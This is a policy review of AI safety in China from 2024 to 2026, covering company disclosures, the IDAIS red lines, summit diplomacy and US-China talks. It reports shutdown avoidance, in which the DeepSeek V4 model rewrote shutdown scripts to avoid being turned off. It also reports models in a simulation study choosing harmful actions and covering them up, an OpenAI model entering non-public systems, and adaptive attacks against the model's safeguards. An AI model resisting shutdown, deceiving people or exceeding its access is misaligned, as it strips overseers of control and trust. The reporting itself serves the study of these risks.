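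The evidence for this is weak. National bodies later wrote about several of the same subjects, especially testing and early warning, but there is no documented case of a national rule that came from one of these local policies. The national government had already set up ethics reviews and registration in 2023, before several of the local policies appeared. Scientists, foreign governments and new AI incidents could also have prompted officials at both levels to act.

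Local governments were the first to create AI safety institutions. Shanghai set up an AI safety laboratory in July 2024 and Beijing did so in September, when China had no national AI safety institute.

### What companies disclosed in spring 2024

Three developers had recently described how they made new models safe. All three descriptions were thin on frontier risks.

Shanghai AI Laboratory trained InternLM2 with a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model learns which answers people prefer, and developers train the main model to score well on it. The laboratory used a single reward model with different instructions for different kinds of preference, and ran three rounds of training to reduce reward hacking. Zhou, Ng and Tse point out that the laboratory didn't show in its technical report how it measured success, and that it mainly tested performance.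 The laboratory tested InternLM2's safety separately, with SALAD-Bench.

Zhipu AI's paper on its ChatGLM models was mostly about getting them to follow users' intentions. It treated safety as avoiding harmful, toxic or controversial content. Tang Jie, the company's chief scientist, said he was working on "superalignment", which means aligning very advanced AI with human values, but Zhipu had released no research papers on it. DeepSeek wrote that its ultimate aim was to align DeepSeek-V2 with human values, but it reported no safety benchmarks in its paper.

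Ant Group made the boldest claim about staffing. Ni Xingjun, a senior vice president, said in December 2023 that nearly 20% of the technical staff on its large models worked on ethics. Zhou, Ng and Tse could not verify this. They found partial support in an international standard for testing the security of language models, because its lead authors all came from Ant. But that standard is about defending models from attack, which is only one part of safety. The percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the team or what counted as ethics work, which could include ordinary content moderation.

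Alibaba and Tencent published longer discussions of frontier risks in December 2023 and January 2024. Tencent's had a full chapter on value alignment. These papers show that people in the companies knew about the international debate, but they are weaker evidence of what the companies do than test results would be.

Industry alliances concentrated on content and data, although the AI Industry Alliance's safety benchmark included two tests of AI "consciousness", which checked whether a model appealed for rights or showed "anti-humanity tendencies". The Cyber Security Association of China, which the internet regulator oversees, had released a collection of Chinese training data and carried out safety/security tests, but did not specify what the tests covered.

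### Promises and published tests since then

Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, signed a safety pledge through the AI Industry Alliance in December 2024. They promised "appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects and more research on frontier safety, but Concordia AI found no timelines for carrying out the pledge. Thirteen companies signed further commitments on AI agents in February 2026.

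Few companies have published evidence that would let outsiders check such promises. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had results at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

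These figures measure only what companies publish. Companies must test public chatbots to register them, and they may run other tests privately. Many of the models came out before the 2024 pledge, and a count of all releases gives a minor model the same weight as a company's best one. Still, the nine companies include most of China's best-known developers, and 31 is a very low number. It suggests the lack of disclosure that Zhou, Ng and Tse described in spring 2024 was still normal more than two years later.

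DeepSeek has recently become a partial exception. It commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and says that DeepSeek couldn't change or veto the findings and that the two agreed on payment in advance. Concordia AI has a commercial interest in being hired again, but it published several results unfavorable to DeepSeek.

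The evaluators tested the model for risks in five areas (cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and found it less dangerous in all of them than the strongest open and proprietary models. It could help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but couldn't complete an attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests.

Its safeguards were weaker, and attacks that adapted to the model's defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Without extra guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. The evaluators advise caution about the shutdown results because the model often recognised that it was in a test. They also worked through an online interface, without access to the model's internal workings.

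This is far more than DeepSeek disclosed about V2, and it covers the frontier risks that were missing in 2024. The results without guardrails are especially important because DeepSeek releases the model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model without guardrails.

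## Did the report show China and other countries converging on AI risk?

In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse concluded that the major powers' views on AI safety had grown closer since early 2023. They cited China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration, its statement with France, its agreement to hold official talks with the United States, and a United Nations resolution it co-sponsored. They found more change in China's diplomacy than in its regulations.

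| Agreement | Parties | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | China, the United States, Britain, 25 other countries and the EU | To sustain "an inclusive global dialogue" and continue research on frontier AI safety |
| Xi-Biden meeting, November 2023 | China and the United States | To start official talks on AI |
| UN General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | All member states, on an American proposal with more than 120 co-sponsors | Mostly to spread the benefits of AI; one section supports testing, reporting of misuse and sharing information on risks |
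| Joint statement, 6 May 2024 | China and France | To discuss AI governance further, with Chinese help in preparing the 2025 AI summit in Paris |

As Zhou, Ng and Tse describe them, none of these agreements limits what a developer may build or release, and General Assembly resolutions don't bind governments. The Bletchley Declaration has the strongest language on risk. Its signatories recognised the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

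China's position had also changed less than the signatures suggest. Wu Zhaohui, then vice minister of science and technology, told the Bletchley summit that AI must remain under human control. But his ministry had called for the same thing in ethical norms it published in 2021, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) note in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. In 2023, Beijing became willing to sign a joint text on frontier AI with Western governments. That is a real diplomatic change, though "convergence of views" overstates it. Zhou, Ng and Tse don't set out where each government stood in early 2023, so it is hard to measure how far they had moved.

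Chinese leaders also discussed AI safety when answering questions at other events. At Davos in January 2024, Premier Li Qiang spoke of red lines that AI must not cross, to avoid existential risks to humanity. At a press briefing in March, Foreign Minister Wang Yi listed safety, including human control and better interpretability, as one of three things that countries must ensure. According to *AI Safety in China #12*, he also attacked American technology restrictions at the briefing, arguing that they would "undercut humanity's ability to tackle risks".

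China focused less on AI risk in its dealings with African governments. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a statement on AI cooperation at a China-Africa forum in April 2024. It covered joint research, technology transfer, digital infrastructure and training, and its safety content was a brief call for safeguards against "abuse of AI technology and cyber-attacks". China's own General Assembly resolution, which passed in July 2024 with the United States among more than 140 co-sponsors, was also mainly about helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Each power had therefore supported the other's preferred theme at the UN, although doing so required little of either.

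### Talks outside government

Some of the discussion took place in unofficial meetings. Diplomats call a meeting Track 2 if nobody there acts for a government, and Track 1.5 if some officials take part. Participants can try out ideas their governments aren't ready to propose, but they can't commit their governments to anything.

Concordia AI counted eight unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, only two of which were mainly about frontier safety. For comparison, there were more than 40 unofficial dialogues of all kinds between China and the United States alone. Most participants in the AI dialogues were experts in foreign policy or the military. Few were scientists, company representatives or specialists in biosecurity and cybersecurity, which is a drawback when discussing how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

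The gap in biosecurity began to close in 2024. Concordia AI reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, launched a forum on AI and biology that April, and that another dialogue series added the subject. The Brookings Institution and a Tsinghua University centre drew up parallel glossaries of AI terms, which was sensible since one Chinese word covers both safety and security. Unofficial talks have lasted longer than official ones. R. David Edelman had spent seven years in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security when he appeared on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026).

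### Five red lines and a third of the money

The best-known of these dialogues is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Its conveners include Yoshua Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, and two Chinese scientists at Tsinghua, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu.

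At the first meeting, in October 2023, the scientists declared that "coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance is critical" to prevent unacceptable risks to humanity. The second took place in Beijing in March 2024 and drew more people from Chinese companies and policy circles. Signatories included Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance; and Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI. Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed in a personal capacity.

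In Beijing they agreed on five red lines for AI systems:

- replicating or improving themselves autonomously
- seeking power
- assisting in the development of weapons
- carrying out cyberattacks
- deception

They also recommended that governments require developers to register models above a certain level of capability.

These red lines are much more specific than anything in the governments' texts, and Chinese and Western experts chose them together. But a red line also needs a test that shows when a system has crossed it, and someone with the power to act on the result. Yao's group had declared deception off limits, for example, but a year later nobody had agreed what should happen when models already in use were found to deceive. In a paper from March 2025, researchers including Xu Wei of Tsinghua, who is vice dean of an institute that Yao leads, put 12 leading models through 14,400 simulations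 of high-stakes decisions, in settings such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose harmful actions and then tried to cover them up, and those with stronger reasoning were often worse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*.

Both IDAIS statements also made the ambitious demand that governments and companies spend at least one third of their AI research funds on safety and governance. A paper on managing AI risks, which some of the same scientists published in October 2023, called for the same share. In China, Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the developer 01.AI, and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, proposed that companies reserve a lower minimum share of staff or funding for safety, in the range of 10% to 20%. So did Zhang Ya-Qin, although he had helped convene the dialogue that called for one third.

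The two proposals aren't strictly comparable, because the lower one applied only to companies and could be met by assigning staff. Even 10% would have been a big increase for most developers, if the later estimate of five to ten alignment and harm-reduction staff at each main Chinese company is roughly right. Zhou, Ng and Tse point out that the idea of any minimum had previously been almost absent from Chinese debate, but no Chinese company or ministry adopted either figure as a rule.

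At a third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists shifted their focus from red lines to institutions. They called for safety frameworks for frontier developers, global funding for safety research, and coordination between national oversight bodies.

### Did the concern spread beyond a small circle?

Zhou, Ng and Tse describe the Chinese experts in these dialogues as a small but influential group. They cite two scientists as evidence that the warnings were reaching politicians. Gao Wen, who had briefed Xi Jinping and other leaders on AI in 2018, wrote two articles in late 2023 for newspapers under the Central Party School and the party's publicity department. He warned that artificial general intelligence could lead to the "extinction of humanity" and called for alignment. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute that works on general AI, spoke about loss of control to delegates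 of China's top political advisory body. But he also presented a case for development, describing routes to building such systems and China's advantages in the competition.

Biosecurity was a newer subject. Zhang Weiwen, who heads a biosafety centre at Tianjin University, said in October 2023 that China needed people trained to manage the risks of AI combined with synthetic biology. In January 2024, Zhang Ruiqing, a researcher at a think tank directly under the State Council, published one of the first detailed Chinese analyses of these risks, distinguishing two dangers. Language models can help non-experts find out how to misuse biology, while specialised design tools could help create harmful substances that aren't on existing control lists. The design tools would make the worst attacks worse, even if they didn't enable more people to carry one out.

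There are a few signs of interest elsewhere. An engineer at a committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, wrote that loss of control could be an existential risk, although the article was mainly about political, military and economic security. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, 15 of 107 forums (14%) were about safety or governance in 2024, up from 10 of 133 (8%) the year before. None of the seven AI forums at the Zhongguancun Forum, another large government-backed technology conference, had that focus.

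Public opinion is even harder to judge. *The Paper*, a state-backed news outlet, ran the only relevant new poll in early March 2024, and 63% of respondents agreed that continued development of AI might lead to loss of control. More than two thirds of respondents were under 35, and the poll didn't define "loss of control" or measure how people weighed the dangers against the benefits. Zhou, Ng and Tse say it did not clarify public opinion.

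Another reason for caution is that counting each statement, paper and institution as separate evidence of Chinese concern means counting the same handful of people several times. Yao and Xue signed IDAIS statements, co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks in *Science* with Western scientists, and later helped build China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. Fu also signed IDAIS statements and helped build the Chinese counterpart.

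### From Geneva to Paris

The American and Chinese governments held their first AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the day the Spring 2024 report came out. Zhou, Ng and Tse had expected frontier safety to be on the agenda because Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, had said in April that it would be. Concordia AI thinks the two sides may have discussed catastrophic misuse and loss of control, because the director of the US AI Safety Institute attended. But Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a meeting about military uses of AI and calls it "a mismatch" because the United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

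Six months later, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. This is the only real limit on AI that the two governments have agreed on. It covers an extremely dangerous use of AI, but it is narrow and leaves a lot undefined. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on which uses are unacceptable. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* sets out his proposals and reports that the governments held no further formal discussions of AI risks for the next year and a half.

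Zhipu AI was the only Chinese developer among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and two more Chinese firms had joined by early 2025. The commitments come closer to setting a limit on risk than the Bletchley Declaration does, because they ask each company to define the level of risk it would find unacceptable. But according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after July 2025, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments. Compliance among foreign companies was also patchy.

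China sent a vice premier to the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, less than a year after the report. It had sent only a vice minister to Bletchley. More than 60 signatories, including China, endorsed the final statement, but the United States and Britain, the two governments that had done most to put frontier risk on the agenda, did not. The statement was mostly about development, so refusing to sign it didn't amount to rejecting safety. Still, the refusals complicate the convergence claim, which Zhou, Ng and Tse had based on China joining texts that Western governments already supported.

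Chinese institutions used the Paris summit to launch the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they present as China's version of an AI safety institute. Its eight founding members include Tsinghua, Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. A founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. By contrast, France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control.

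The association has far fewer resources than its British and American counterparts, which test models themselves. Singer and colleagues found that its main job was to represent China abroad and that its relationship with the government was unclear. They suspect that Beijing supported it mostly to have a voice in international discussions. They add in a later essay for AI Frontiers that an official of the state planning agency had confirmed government backing, but that the association had no dedicated staff or budget. Some of its members do test models, so it could in time become more than a meeting place. Contact with Americans became harder in March 2025, when the US government put one member, the Beijing Academy of AI, on a trade blacklist. The listing doesn't forbid scientific discussions, but it makes people nervous about them.

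### Talks resume in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the meeting produced no joint statement, cooperation project or rules on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors such as terrorists.

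Chinese experts welcomed the talks, with conditions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggested narrow projects, including parallel exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University was open to the countries exchanging methods for testing models, but said China would not accept compliance rules that the United States had written alone. Cai also warned against using security as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. These objections concern who sets the limits, and they would apply even if both countries agreed about the risks.

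The first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in New York. China's commerce ministry described it as part of the "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That gives the talks a regular slot and senior attention, but it could also expose them to tariff disputes. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that unrelated disputes derailed earlier efforts.

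Trump and Xi then met in Washington and announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts. They are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote about "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese government wrote about AI.

An incident channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. If an American model broke into a Chinese network by accident, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. But by mid-November neither government had explained who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered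 non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, and an official could not tell from the public texts whether a similar intrusion in China would be serious enough to report.

Bessent also expected to discuss safety checks before release and human authority over important decisions. Those subjects could lead to real limits, but China's public summary didn't list them. The next session was due in November, and as of the 17th the governments had not announced a separate date.

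### The slowdown that Beijing refused

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down in making their models more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

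This doesn't prove that China doesn't share the concern. Amodei also wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible" and to maintain export controls on chips, so even a Chinese official who was terrified of losing control of AI would have had reasons to refuse his terms. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes the researcher Gabriel Wagner, who saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. The same week, TC260 published the third version of its framework, with its warnings about AI that improves itself. The slowdown wasn't American policy either, since Trump had just dismissed fears of extinction from AI as a "hoax".

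Chinese scientists responded more fully in Hong Kong on 2 December, after Amodei and Altman had published new essays on the subject. In 2024, Zhou, Ng and Tse had cited Gao Wen's warning about extinction, but in Hong Kong he said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, argued that evidence and the market should set the pace, with strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the debate, based on the *South China Morning Post*'s report.

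Gao would still restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which is close to the first of the red lines from Beijing. Xue Lan, who chaired the panel, said this would be hard in practice because the companies that build the leading models might not know in advance when one of them will exceed the limits they have set.
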